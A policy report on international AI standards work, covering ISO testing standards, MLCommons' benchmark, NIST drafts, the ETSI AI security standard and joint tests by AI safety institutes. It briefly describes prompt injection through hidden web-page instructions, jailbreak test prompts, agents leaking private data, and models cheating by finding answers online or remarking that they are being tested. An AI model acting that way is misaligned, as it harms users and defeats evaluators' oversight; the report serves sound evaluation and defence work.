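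MLCommons often compares its work with the New Car Assessment Program, whose crash-test ratings it credits with raising the market share of five-star cars from almost nothing to more than 86 per cent. The comparison supports using simple public grades, but the American programme is run by the US government's road safety agency, not by carmakers.

The conflict is harder to resolve because nobody outside MLCommons can repeat an official AILuminate test. Publishing the test's prompts and evaluators would ruin it. The ITU's evaluators also had ties to the industry, but this mattered less because anyone could repeat the ITU's calculation of a 5G data rate. One solution would be to let an AI Safety Institute inspect AILuminate's prompts and evaluators in confidence, test a sample of the verdicts and publish its opinion. The institute would not need to write its own benchmark.

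### Singapore's two routes into the work

Singapore presented Part 8 as its own proposal when it hosted SC 42's meeting in April 2026. IMDA and EnterpriseSG's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026) is the joint announcement by the Infocomm Media Development Authority, which regulates and promotes the country's digital industries, and Enterprise Singapore, its enterprise agency. ISO/IEC had already begun the project on 12 September 2025, and the published text of Part 2 mentions it. More than 250 experts had a chance to discuss it at the meeting.

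According to IMDA and Enterprise Singapore, Part 8 builds on three pieces of IMDA's work. AI Verify is a testing framework and software toolkit that checks AI systems against internationally recognised principles. The Starter Kit is guidance on testing the safety and reliability of applications built on language models. The Global AI Assurance Sandbox lets organisations try such testing in practice. Singapore had thus used its methods at home before asking other countries to agree on a common version, as India did with its rural 5G technology.

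Singapore's AI Safety Institute is a separate body, based at Nanyang Technological University. The announcement mentions it only as part of the country's general commitment to trustworthy AI, not as a contributor to Part 8. Its staff may have advised the national delegation, but only IMDA's contribution is documented. The case is therefore good evidence that a government can bring test methods to ISO, but not that an AI safety institute can.

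The institutes did have an indirect influence. The ISO/IEC proposal for Part 8 cites the joint testing exercises that an international network of institutes held in November 2024 and February 2025, a red-teaming guide from Japan's institute, and Inspect, the British institute's testing software. It presents the institutes' practice of combining red teaming with benchmarks as a model to follow. The institutes did not need formal liaison status for this, since they published their methods and a national delegation took them to the committee.

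Singapore also helps develop the detailed tests. The AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit that released the AI Verify toolkit, was MLCommons' partner in developing AILuminate and leads the work on a Chinese-language version. Singapore therefore influences both the general document and one of the benchmarks that could sit beneath it. This overlap should help keep the two consistent, but a weakness in the shared approach could affect both without anyone independent noticing.

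Singapore also used the April meeting to widen participation. It held a training workshop with the American National Standards Institute for South-East Asian countries, and hosted an ISO workshop for standards bodies and policymakers from 15 countries. Training could help newcomers contribute sooner, though it will not give small delegations more staff.

### Whether ISO should be writing Part 8

Roberts and Ziosi would leave fast-changing test methods to consortia and institutes, but Part 8 seems to do the opposite. Its supporters argue in the ISO/IEC proposal that current methods are fragmented and that industry, including the companies that develop models, increasingly wants a common approach. They would also keep Part 8 "qualitative" and "objective-driven", without technical details such as a minimum number of prompts.

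On that description, Part 8 would fit the proposed division of work. It could require testers to define a violation before they begin, record the model's settings and report the uncertainty in their results. Those instructions would have suited the chatbots of 2023 as well as current models. The risk is that the drafters will also describe particular attacks, which developers may have learned to block before the document appears. If Part 8 took as long as Part 2, it would come out in May 2029. ISO's new time limit should prevent that, but a text that met the limit could still reach its final ballot as late as September 2028.

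Part 8's scope may become outdated sooner than its advice, because it covers systems that receive text and return text, while developers increasingly sell agents that use other software and models that work with images and sound. Part 8 also duplicates some of the guidance from the international network of institutes, of which Singapore is a member. The network completed that guidance, its first on good testing practice, in July 2026, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Part 8 could refer to it for current techniques, so the committee would not have to negotiate its own version.

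Leaving out every number creates a different problem. The proposal is meant to produce results that people can reproduce and compare, but two companies could follow purely qualitative rules with tests of very different strength. If a chatbot gives a harmful answer to 1 per cent of the relevant prompts, a test with ten randomly chosen prompts has a 90 per cent chance of finding no violation (0.99^10). With 1,000 prompts, the number AILuminate uses for each hazard, the chance is less than one in 20,000.

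Part 8 could rule out such weak tests without fixing the number of prompts. It could require testers to state a violation rate in advance and use enough prompts to have a 95 per cent chance of detecting it. A rate of 1 per cent would require at least 299 prompts, and a rate of 0.1 per cent about 3,000. The rule would stay valid when prompts, models and attacks changed, and any consortium or institute could design a test to meet it.

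MLCommons would easily meet the 1 per cent condition. That calls for care, because it is helping to write a document on what makes a good benchmark while offering a benchmark that users will judge by that document. Its experts are valuable to the committee because they know the practical problems better than most national delegates do. But they would naturally favour criteria that AILuminate already meets, such as large sets of single prompts, over criteria that it does not, such as long conversations or attacks that adapt to the model.

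## Government drafts handed to standards bodies in the United States and Britain

The American and British governments each ask the public for comments, draft a document in the format of a standard, and give it to a standards body to finish. They have done more of the writing than Singapore, which proposed a subject to SC 42 and offered its own testing methods as a starting point, but the committee's experts are writing that text. Britain's draft, on the cyber security of AI, became a European standard in December 2025. NIST released its first full draft in July 2026 and had not submitted anything to a standards body by the end of that month.

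### How NIST's zero drafts work

NIST announced the pilot in March 2025. A "zero draft" is a nearly complete text that accompanies a proposal for a new standard, so the committee does not have to begin with a blank page. According to NIST, people kept raising two problems that are hard to solve together. They need AI standards quickly, and the standards need contributions from many kinds of experts who rarely attend committees. NIST tries to collect those contributions before the formal procedure begins:

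1. NIST suggests topics and asks the public which ones matter most, how broad each should be and what existing material to use.
2. It publishes an outline for each topic it selects.
3. It uses the comments to write a full draft.
4. It revises the draft, with more rounds of comment if necessary.
5. It submits the result to a standards body as a proposal for a new project.

Anyone can email comments to NIST, and organisations can host sessions where NIST listens to their members. *AI Standards Zero Drafts*, a slide presentation by Dunietz, the official who leads the work, also lists NIST's AI consortium as a source of input. Sending an email takes far less time than the 18 months a newcomer may need to feel comfortable in an ISO committee. But NIST decides what to do with each comment, and commenting does not give anyone a place on the committee that later changes the text.

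NIST offered four topics and chose two of them, testing and the documentation of datasets and models. It set aside terminology for the parts of an AI system and ways to reduce the risks of synthetic content.

NIST intends both drafts for SC 42. They would first go to INCITS/AI, the private-sector-led committee that represents the United States on SC 42. INCITS/AI could decline to propose a draft, and SC 42 could decline to accept it. Once NIST hands over a draft, it expects to be "just one voice among many" and does not plan to maintain the document. It would therefore give up more control than C2PA, which still decides who can sign Content Credentials.

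### The outline on testing

NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing*, an outline from July 2025, describes a general framework. Much of it distinguishes between terms that people use inconsistently. Suppose a hospital wants software that summarises patients' notes. In NIST's scheme, evaluation is the general term for judging whether the software meets a set of criteria, and it could include interviews with doctors. Verification checks the software against its written specification, such as a limit of 200 words per summary. Validation checks whether the software meets the hospital's needs, so the evaluator has to know how doctors will use it. Testing is a method of evaluation that follows a strict, repeatable procedure, such as scoring the summaries of 500 sample notes.

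These distinctions affect who can do the work. A company that develops a language model can test it thoroughly but cannot validate it for a hospital whose needs it doesn't know. The hospital knows its needs but lacks the developer's technical knowledge.

The outline confines specific test methods to an appendix because "the field is developing too rapidly" to standardise them. Roberts and Ziosi make the same division. But SC 42 published its own overview of AI testing, ISO/IEC 42119-2, four months after NIST's outline. NIST wants its framework to provide context for ISO's testing standards and asked reviewers how the two would fit together. SC 42 has just spent more than three years on its overview and may be reluctant to start another.

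By 30 July 2026, a year after the outline, NIST had not published a full draft on testing.

### The first full draft

Work on documentation has gone further. NIST released an outline on 12 September 2025 and took comments until 17 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology opened consultation on standard on documentation* (2025). The original topic included whole AI systems, but NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on Documentation of AI datasets* (2025) narrowed it to datasets and models. The full draft followed in July 2026.

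*Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026) advises companies on producing public documentation and provides one template for datasets and another for models. The model template has eight main fields, of which only the one identifying the model is compulsory. The draft recommends a field on the company's governance practices and makes the other six optional: intended use, usage rights, design, training, evaluation and maintenance. A developer could therefore leave out every test result and still claim to follow the template. If it publishes results, it must put them in the evaluation field, where buyers can find them and compare them with other companies' results.

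Anyone may write a "profile", a separate document that can make the template stricter for a particular use. A profile can add fields or make optional fields required, but it cannot relax the template. The draft comes with more detailed default profiles, which organisations may replace with their own.

A group of hospitals could write a profile for medical models that requires test results, including each test's name, version, setup and score. SC 42 would maintain the template, and the hospitals could update their profile without an ISO vote. This would divide the work more clearly than the ISO/IEC 42119 series does, because the template would contain rules for the profiles based on it. However, a developer could still use the template alone unless a customer or regulator required the profile.

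The Center for Democracy & Technology, an American digital rights group, criticised the narrower scope in comments summarised in CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance*. It argued that many of the most serious risks come from the way the parts of a system interact. A chatbot, for example, may rely on a separate filter to block harmful replies. The draft defines a model as its architecture and parameters, so the filter falls outside that definition. NIST says that documenting whole systems is a less mature practice, with little literature to build on. The Center found several research frameworks for it and wanted NIST to commit to the subject as future work.

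NIST took comments on the draft until 16 September 2026 and said the next revision might be the final one. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026) noted on 31 July that NIST still planned to submit the result to a standards body.

### CAISI and its benchmark guidance

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the American AI Safety Institute, is part of NIST, but the zero drafts come from a different NIST group, led by Dunietz. CAISI's contribution is closer to the detailed work that Roberts and Ziosi would assign to institutes.

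Its main document on method, the draft NIST AI 800-2, recommends practices for running automated benchmark tests on language models. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which invited comments until 31 March 2026, explains that consistent practices for making such tests valid, transparent and reproducible are only starting to emerge. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) urges attention to its researchers' findings on the reliability of AI agents. NAAIMES (2026), the international network of institutes, already refers evaluators to the draft for help with testing agents.

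NIST can revise this guidance without asking SC 42. It now divides the work roughly as proposed, but within one agency, giving general texts to the standards body and publishing advice on test methods under its own name. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) reports that in August 2026 NIST also released NIST AI 200-2, a four-stage method for organisations that want to design their own evaluations. A company looking for American advice on testing AI now has to reconcile three NIST documents, two drafts and an outline.

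CAISI's future is also uncertain because no law establishes it. On 25 June 2026 the science committee of the House of Representatives voted unanimously for a bill that would establish it in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation, dropping the word "standards". It would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, compared with up to $10 million for 2026. The bill's sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, called $20 million "insufficient" and proposed an amendment for $100 million, but withdrew it because nobody yet knew the right figure.

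The bill then needed to pass the full House and the Senate. Obernolte was also working on a broader draft law that would combine it with limits on state AI laws, a much more disputed subject. In mid-September, St. George (2026) reported in *AI regulation stalls in Congress as House votes on data center costs* that Congress was not expected to vote on AI regulation soon. Legal status would matter for standards work because an ISO project can last three years, and an administration can reorganise or close an office that exists only by executive decision.

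### Standards for AI agents

CAISI launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* sets out three pillars:

1. Support industry in developing standards for agents, and US leadership in international standards bodies.
2. Encourage open-source protocols that a community of developers maintains.
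3. Pay for and conduct research on the security and identity of agents.

Identity matters because an airline that receives a booking from an AI agent needs to know whom the agent represents and how much the agent is allowed to spend. If every airline checked this differently, developers would have to adapt their agents to each one.

Companies have already written the best-known protocols. Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol in 2024 as a common way to connect AI models to outside tools and data, such as a calendar or customer database. Google released Agent2Agent in 2025 so that agents from different companies could pass tasks to each other. Both companies have since handed their protocols to foundations under the Linux Foundation, so competitors can help run them.

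The government supports this work from outside. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) describes meetings with developers, studies of gaps in existing standards, and efforts to find and remove barriers between protocols. The National Science Foundation invests in the security of open-source projects, including agent protocols. NIST also develops security tests that can inform protocol writers and help customers compare products. In Hennessy and Mügge's terms, this is orchestration, because the government can offer the foundations only money, expertise and attention.

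The connecting parts of these protocols are interoperability standards, so companies need little pressure to adopt them. Security is a weaker selling point because a careless agent may leak information about people who never chose to use it. A government institute is therefore most useful on the third pillar, where it can test for weaknesses companies might be slow to look for.

If the owners of a mature protocol wanted an international standard, they could follow SPDX through JTC 1's route for outside specifications.

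### Britain's code and ETSI

Britain started with a full draft code of practice containing 12 principles, which the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published on 15 May 2024 for comment until 9 August. The UK government's *A call for views on the cyber security of AI* proposed a voluntary code first, then a global standard based on it. DSIT wrote the code with help from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). As in Singapore, the AI Safety Institute was not the main author, and it concentrated on testing advanced models.

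The code covers attacks on AI systems but leaves out most of the harm that the systems themselves might do. An attacker might corrupt training data, or hide instructions in a web page so that an agent reading it follows them. Under the code, organisations should train their staff about such threats, keep track of their models and data, check their suppliers, test systems before release and monitor them in use. The code does not set a particular test or pass mark.

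The UK government's *Government response on AI cyber security* (2025) reports that DSIT received 123 responses and that 80 per cent of those who answered the main question supported the plan. NCSC's *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice and Technical Standard* adds that officials held 12 workshops and that five of the responses came from governments. Of the 72 organisations that gave their location, 54 per cent were British and 26 per cent North American. The government's list of countries and regions includes none in Africa or Latin America.

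The comments led to a thirteenth principle, on what to do with a model and its data at the end of their life. DSIT also replaced the term "data controller", which already had a meaning in data protection law, and commissioned a separate guide to implementing the code. Of the respondents, 45 per cent found the existing detail sufficient, 32 per cent wanted more and the rest did not know. DSIT wrongly described the 45 per cent as a majority and gave this as one reason for not adding more detail to the code itself.

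According to techUK's *Government invites views on interventions to secure Artificial Intelligence*, DSIT had hoped to send the code to ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, in September 2024. DSIT published the revised code on 31 January 2025 but had yet to submit it. The government chose ETSI because industry has a large role there, its standards are free, and it usually works quickly. Unlike ISO, ETSI also admits companies as members.

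ETSI finished its version, TS 104 223, on 15 April 2025, less than 11 weeks after the code came out. (An ETSI "Technical Specification" is a different type of document from an ISO one.) ETSI (2025) presented the document as an international benchmark with 13 principles and 72 more detailed provisions, and its announcement did not mention Britain. Infosecurity Magazine's *ETSI Unveils New Baseline Requirements for Securing AI* pointed out the omission and could see no difference between the new text and the British code. Cadzow (2025), the committee's chair, told a workshop that the specification was based on the British consultation.

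### From specification to European Standard

ETSI then turned the specification into a European Standard, EN 304 223, which has higher status. According to ETSI's *Standards making process*, at least four members have to propose such a standard, and national standards bodies then consult at home and vote, with larger countries' votes counting for more. The consultation and vote together last 90 days. Britain's consultation included an online session on 6 November 2025, listed in AI Standards Hub's *ETSI EN 304 223 (Securing Artificial Intelligence)* (2025), at which DSIT presented the draft to industry, academics and civil society.

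ETSI adopted the standard on 8 December 2025 and announced it on 14 January 2026. National bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standards.

The thirteen principles kept their titles, but the status of the references changed. ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models* (2025), the April text, listed 21 outside documents as "necessary" for applying it. They included white papers from Google, Cisco and Amazon, a 2023 test version of OpenAI's internal safety policy, and both a draft and the finished version of a NIST framework. Taken literally, this meant that a small British software company needed OpenAI's policy to follow the specification. ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2026), the European Standard, has no necessary references and lists all 21 as background reading. It also refers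 to a new document on how to check whether a system complies.

ETSI is thus writing the detailed layers itself. It has supplemented the standard with the implementation guide, which grew out of the British one, and the document on checking compliance. ETSI (2026) also announced a report that will apply the principles to generative AI, with more prescriptive specifications where necessary. Having one organisation do this work, instead of dividing it between several, keeps the documents consistent. But ETSI's speed here is not evidence that it could keep a benchmark up to date, because these documents deal with security practices, which change more slowly than tests of what a model can do.

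The UK government promised to update its own code to match ETSI's text. In January 2026 techUK expected this soon, according to *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* (2026), but in May the government's page for its *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* (2025) still had the January 2025 version.

The government had used this route before, when it published a code on the security of connected household devices in 2018. ETSI followed with a standard in February 2019 (Bird & Bird, *European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) publishes new standard on cybersecurity*). British law has since made some of the main requirements compulsory, including a ban on easily guessed default passwords. The AI code could become compulsory in the same way, although the government has so far kept it voluntary.

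### Why Britain moved faster

The table gives the approximate number of months that each step took.

| Step | US: documentation | US: testing | Britain: cyber security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement to outline | 6 | 4 | No separate outline |
| Outline to full draft | 10 | No draft after 12 | No separate outline |
| Full draft to end of comments | 1.5 | | 3 |
| End of comments to final government text | | | 6 |
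| Government text to ETSI specification | | | 2.5 |
| ETSI specification to European Standard | | | 8 |

Britain went from a public draft to a European Standard in just under 19 months. NIST took about as long to get from announcing its pilot to the end of comments on one draft. The comparison makes Britain look somewhat faster than it was, because its figure excludes the research and writing before May 2024, while NIST's includes the time it spent asking the public to choose a topic. NIST was quicker on the one step both have completed, from full draft to end of comments.

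The drafts also covered different subjects. Britain could draw on years of ordinary security practice and on guidelines for secure AI that its NCSC and the American cyber security agency had published in 2023. NIST was trying out a new procedure and had to settle basic questions, such as how to distinguish a model from a system.

The choice of standards body matters more at the next stage. An ETSI committee can publish a specification without a vote of national bodies, and even ETSI's European Standards need only one combined consultation and vote. SC 42 takes a document through several stages and has a worldwide membership. Suppose NIST takes as long as Britain did to get from full draft to final text, and so finishes in April 2027, and INCITS/AI sends the document on immediately. If SC 42 then used only the default voting and comment periods, with no time for redrafting, the final vote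 would close in January 2028. That would be 34 months after NIST announced the pilot, and ISO now allows a project only 36 months to reach the same vote.

The zero drafts may save SC 42 time without producing a standard much sooner. If the experts already agree, skipping the committee stage would save at least eight weeks. Later drafts should also come faster once NIST has a working procedure. For now, there is better evidence that the pilot widens participation, since anyone with an email account could comment on a text that would otherwise have started inside a working group.

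### National interests

A government that writes the first draft may carry its country's interests into an international body, and both governments are open about their ambitions. Through its initiative, CAISI seeks "U.S. leadership in international standards bodies", and it writes of "cementing U.S. dominance at the technological frontier". The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025), a business lobby, called NIST's role in preparing drafts essential to American leadership in AI. In *World-leading AI cyber security standard to protect digital economy*, the UK government promised that the ETSI standard would cement the country's position as a world leader.

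The practical advantages are real but more modest than this language suggests. The British government expected companies that adopted its code early to comply at least partly with the ETSI standard as soon as it appeared. Competitors elsewhere would start later. The author of a first draft also decides what to leave out. NIST excluded whole AI systems and made most of the fields in its draft optional before any other country had a formal say. Those choices may be sound, but they also suit companies that sell models and would rather publish less.

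Defenders of government drafts can reply that every text needs other countries' support. An American draft must win votes in SC 42 to become a project and again to pass the enquiry stage, and the United States has only one vote each time. Somebody also has to write the first version of any standard, and NIST puts its name on its drafts and publishes the comments, whereas ISO's working groups do not publish who wrote what.

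ETSI's experience shows that a vote can give only limited reassurance. National bodies approved EN 304 223, but ETSI had already moved the 21 references to background reading in the draft it sent them in September 2025. The titles of the principles, the references and the definitions were the same before and after the vote. Perhaps the text was uncontroversial, since it contains advice such as installing security updates. But the decisions that shaped it were made earlier, in a British consultation and an ETSI committee. ETSI called the result "globally applicable", although only European standards bodies voted on it.

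A vote works better against a text that many countries dislike than against an omission that few delegations notice. SC 42 could ask a government that submits a draft to list the main choices it made, the alternatives it rejected and the comments it received from abroad. NIST already does some of this in its notes to reviewers, where it explains why it left out whole systems and asks them to suggest a better boundary.

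Governments can also write the first draft together. Agencies from 18 countries endorsed the 2023 security guidelines that Britain's code drew on, so some of the code's content had support abroad well before ETSI received it.

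## The International Network: AI Safety Institutes agreeing test methods among themselves

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is a standing group in which the AI Safety Institutes, or the nearest equivalents, of nine countries and the European Union work out together how to test advanced AI. It has run three joint tests and published two agreed texts. It works faster than ISO because it is small and has few procedures. But China is not a member, and the Network has no documented formal link with ISO.

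### From San Francisco to San Diego

Governments agreed to create the Network at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 and launched it in San Francisco that November. The members are Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. They signed a mission statement at the launch, which also brought more than $11 million for research on AI-generated content, according to Jackson (2024), in *UK, US, EU Authorities Gather in San Francisco to Discuss AI Safety*.

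Shortly before the network's launch, Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024) pointed out in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* that the network "is not a standard-setting body". It had no secretariat and no written rules for admitting members or making decisions, so they described it as a gathering of organisations rather than an organisation itself. They still expected it to help its members agree on good practice, which could later feed into formal standards. The British and American governments did most of the administrative work at first, and Britain is the coordinator for 2026.

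In December 2025 the members met in San Diego, alongside a major AI research conference, under their present name. Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation* reports that Britain's AI minister stressed that progress rests on public trust. The new name leaves out "safety", as the American and British institutes' new names already did. The Network now concentrates on the science of evaluation, which makes agreement easier because governments can agree on how to measure a risk without agreeing on how much of it to accept.

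### Three institutes test the same model

The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran a pilot in October and November 2024. They tested Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model that anyone can download, on public benchmarks to find out whether separate teams would get the same results. International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* gives these scores:

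| Institute | GSM8K, % correct | Instructions for SQuAD2.0 | SQuAD2.0 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 96.2 (at first 89.9) | Basic, with four examples | 77.5 |
| Britain | 94.8 | Basic, no examples | 73.3 |
| United States | 96.4 | Detailed, with step-by-step reasoning | 82.7 |

GSM8K is a set of school mathematics word problems. All three teams gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, yet Singapore's first score was 6.5 points below the American one. When the teams shared their code and read the model's answers together, they found that they had set different limits on the length of the reasoning and used different code to extract the final answer. Correcting these differences cut the model's apparent error rate in Singapore's test from 10.1 to 3.8 per cent.

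SQuAD2.0 tests reading comprehension and includes questions the passage does not answer, to see whether the model makes up an answer. The teams deliberately wrote different prompts for this benchmark. The American team worked longest on its instructions and scored 9.4 points higher than the British team.

A specification could prevent the GSM8K problem by supplying one piece of code for reading the answers. Prompts are harder to standardise because the right prompt depends on the test's purpose. To find out whether a model could help with a cyberattack, a tester should look for the most effective prompt, as an attacker would, but to find out how well it serves ordinary customers, the tester should write what customers write. Unless the specification states the purpose, a regulator could receive a score of 73.3 from one competent institute and 82.7 from another.

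Even the corrected GSM8K scores would be hard for a regulator to use with a fixed pass mark. If the mark were 95 per cent, the model would pass in Singapore and the United States but narrowly fail in Britain, where the margin of error was 0.6 points either way. Before the launch, The Future Society's *Safer together* proposed that the institutes recognise each other's evaluations so that developers would not have to repeat tests. The pilot suggests that the institutes would first need a common specification, including a rule for results close to the pass mark.

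### Ten languages and an unreliable judge

The second exercise, in February 2025, tested whether models are as safe in other languages as in English. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how Singapore put up to 699 prompts per language to two downloadable models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and "jailbreaking", meaning attempts to bypass a model's safety rules. Of these prompts, 400 came from MLCommons' AILuminate. Members translated the prompts into nine languages, from French to Telugu, and had their own speakers of those languages assess the replies. On average, they found 85.1 per cent of one model's replies acceptable and 73.7 per cent of the other's. Results in other languages were within about 10 to 15 points of those in English.

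A third language model also graded the replies. Its grades differed from the human annotators' on more than 5 per cent of replies in six of the ten languages, including 18.9 per cent in Japanese, 15.0 per cent in Telugu and 10.6 per cent in Mandarin. Its most common mistake was to accept a reply that opened with a warning and then gave the harmful information.

Japan's institute published a full breakdown of its results for the MLCommons prompts. Of one model's 400 replies, human reviewers found 81 unacceptable, while the automated judge found only 41. AILuminate's own evaluators tend to err the other way, by flagging safe replies. Two organisations could therefore give the same prompts to the same model and report violation rates on either side of the true one. To make results comparable, a specification has to prescribe the judge as well as the prompts, or require testers to check their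 judge against human ratings.

Annotators also disagreed with one another. A French reply and an English reply about disabling copyright protection had similar content, but only the French annotator thought the instructions were detailed enough to use. *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' summary of the exercise, concluded that members needed better grading rules.

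Britain led a separate set of cybersecurity tests. This time the members agreed on prompts and used the same software from the start, which saved them time later. But with a common setup, everyone may make the same mistake. If all three institutes had used Singapore's original code in the pilot, nobody would have had a reason to question the 89.9 figure. A sensible specification would require the common setup for official results and occasionally have a second team write its own version.

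### Testing agents

*Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a July 2025 test of AI agents in which every member except the United States took part. One part tested two models on 156 tasks in each of nine languages, with simulated tools such as email. Some tasks asked for help with fraud, and others could lead the agent to leak private information. One model behaved safely in 46 per cent of tasks on average and the other in 23 per cent.

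One automated judge disagreed with the human annotators on 15 to 36 per cent of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23 to 41 per cent. The annotators had trouble too, because the tasks were ambiguous. For example, they had to decide whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without anonymising it.

In the other part, Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office gave two more models hacking exercises from two benchmarks and changed one setting at a time. Rewording the agent's instructions or removing one of its tools made no significant difference. Making the output more random worsened one model's results but not the other's. The choice of benchmark had by far the largest effect. A developer that could forum-shop among tests would therefore gain more from picking an easy benchmark than from adjusting the settings.

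A specification also has to set how many attempts a model gets at each task and whether a single success counts. On one benchmark, a model solved 45 of the 79 tasks on some of its ten attempts but not others. A single success should probably count when the test is for a dangerous ability, since an attacker can try again. The uncertainty in the average success rate stopped falling after about five attempts, so testers could save money by stopping there.

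### Who does the testing

Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, traced each member's role in the three exercises. The institutes that led an exercise also ran the models and built the tools to analyse the results. Kenya went from assessing Swahili replies to writing new tasks on fraud, but Singapore ran those tasks and its instruments scored them. Canada has no documented model runs either, so national wealth does not fully explain the pattern. The records do not show whether either country wanted a larger role.

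This affects the authority of any common method, because a text that ten members endorse may mainly reflect the choices of two or three. It may also affect quality. The automated judges for the agent tasks were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Swahili. India, where most Telugu and Hindi speakers live, is not a member, and Kenya had little control over the instruments. Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant get direct access to the models and lead at least one part of the work.

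They found no later exercise by the whole Network. Singapore and South Korea have run a smaller one together, after noticing in the July test that agents mishandled sensitive data even when nobody was attacking them. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes this exercise, which covers 12 routine tasks, such as setting up a new employee.

### What the members have agreed

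The San Diego meeting led to a first agreed text in February 2026. UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out eight points. Evaluators should:

- decide in advance what an evaluation is for
- explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the work
- choose settings that suit the type of evaluation
- check the quality of their results
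- report each evaluation separately
- make the main findings clear to non-specialists
- state the uncertainty and test under realistic conditions
- consider different languages and cultures

All of this would fit in an ISO standard, since none of it tells anyone which test to run.

The members left five questions open: whether every evaluation needs a theory of how the thing it measures could cause harm, what to prioritise on a small budget, what to keep secret, how flexible report templates should be, and how to test a whole AI system, not just the model inside it. According to AISI, the British institute, three institutes have since published their own answers. Canada's institute, for example, favours as much openness as possible but would withhold material such as datasets on biological weapons.

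The second text followed in July 2026. International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* builds on NIST AI 800-2, the American draft guidance on benchmarks, and gives outside evaluators a sequence to follow:

1. **Objectives.** The evaluator writes down why it is testing and exactly what it wants to measure, such as the ability to answer graduate-level science questions. It then looks for a benchmark that measures this and is neither too easy nor too hard.
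2. **Protocol.** It settles the prompts, settings and scoring. The scoring should be the same for every model, but the prompts may differ if the aim is to see each model at its best.
3. **Capability elicitation.** It adjusts the prompts and settings until the model shows what it can do. It must not use the questions that will produce the final score, for the same reason that teachers do not hand out the exam paper for revision.
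4. **Running.** It starts with a small trial, keeps complete logs, and records the model version, the provider and every setting.
5. **Debugging.** It reads transcripts to see whether the model misunderstood the task, cheated by finding the answers online, or remarked that it was being tested.

For the third step, the document suggests two to five questions for first experiments, 70 to 80 per cent of the benchmark for tuning, and 20 to 30 per cent for the reported result. On a benchmark of 500 questions, that might leave 125 for the final score. If the model answers 80 per cent of them correctly, the margin of error at 95 per cent confidence is:

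1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 125) ≈ 7 percentage points

That is more than the gap that puzzled the three institutes in the pilot. With all 500 questions, the margin would be 3.5 points. The document calls its percentages a rule of thumb, and an evaluator with a small benchmark would be better off tuning on fewer questions.

These steps would have made the pilot's discrepancies easy to trace. The document is more detailed than a typical standard but less exact than a specification, because two evaluators could follow every step and still use different benchmarks, judges and budgets. There are good reasons not to fix more numbers. In the 2025 hacking exercises, neither model benefited from a budget above a million tokens (the small units of text that models process), but the document refers readers to other British tests in which larger budgets raised the success rate. A committee might have set the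 limit at a million tokens based on the hacking exercises alone.

The omissions are more serious. The document does not cover:

- **red teaming** of a model's safeguards
- **agents**, except where the general advice happens to apply
- **propensities**, meaning how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, as opposed to whether it can
- **human uplift**, meaning how much a model helps a person do something compared with, say, an internet search

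It also leaves out how to build a test and how to interpret the results. An evaluator could follow it and find that a model answers virology questions well, without learning whether the model would give that information to a terrorist or whether the information would help one much. The members took only about seven months from the San Diego meeting to produce this limited text, far less time than SC 42 needed for its overview of AI testing. They plan to work on AI agents next.

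### The missing link to ISO

None of the Network's published texts describes a formal relationship with ISO, IEC or any other standards body. The best practice document's bibliography has 27 entries, none of them an ISO or IEC publication. After the July meeting, AISI called for continued coordination with standards bodies but did not name an arrangement for it. SC 42's liaison list of June 2026 includes no AI Safety Institute.

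The Network would be a stronger candidate for liaison than any single institute because it is multinational. It may be able to obtain category C status, which is limited to one working group, but for category A its members would have to turn their loose arrangement into a legal entity. Until then, national delegations can bring the Network's methods to SC 42, as Singapore did when its proposal for Part 8 cited the joint tests.

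### Fort's three models

*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (Fort, 2024) describes three models for how the institutes could take part in standard-setting, and rates each on responsiveness (whether it can keep up with AI), legitimacy and expertise.

| Model | Responsiveness | Legitimacy | Expertise | Example of a suitable standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
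| Signatories of the Seoul Declaration | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for advanced models |
| The United States and China, perhaps with other signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
| Globally inclusive, through SC 42 | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for interpretability |

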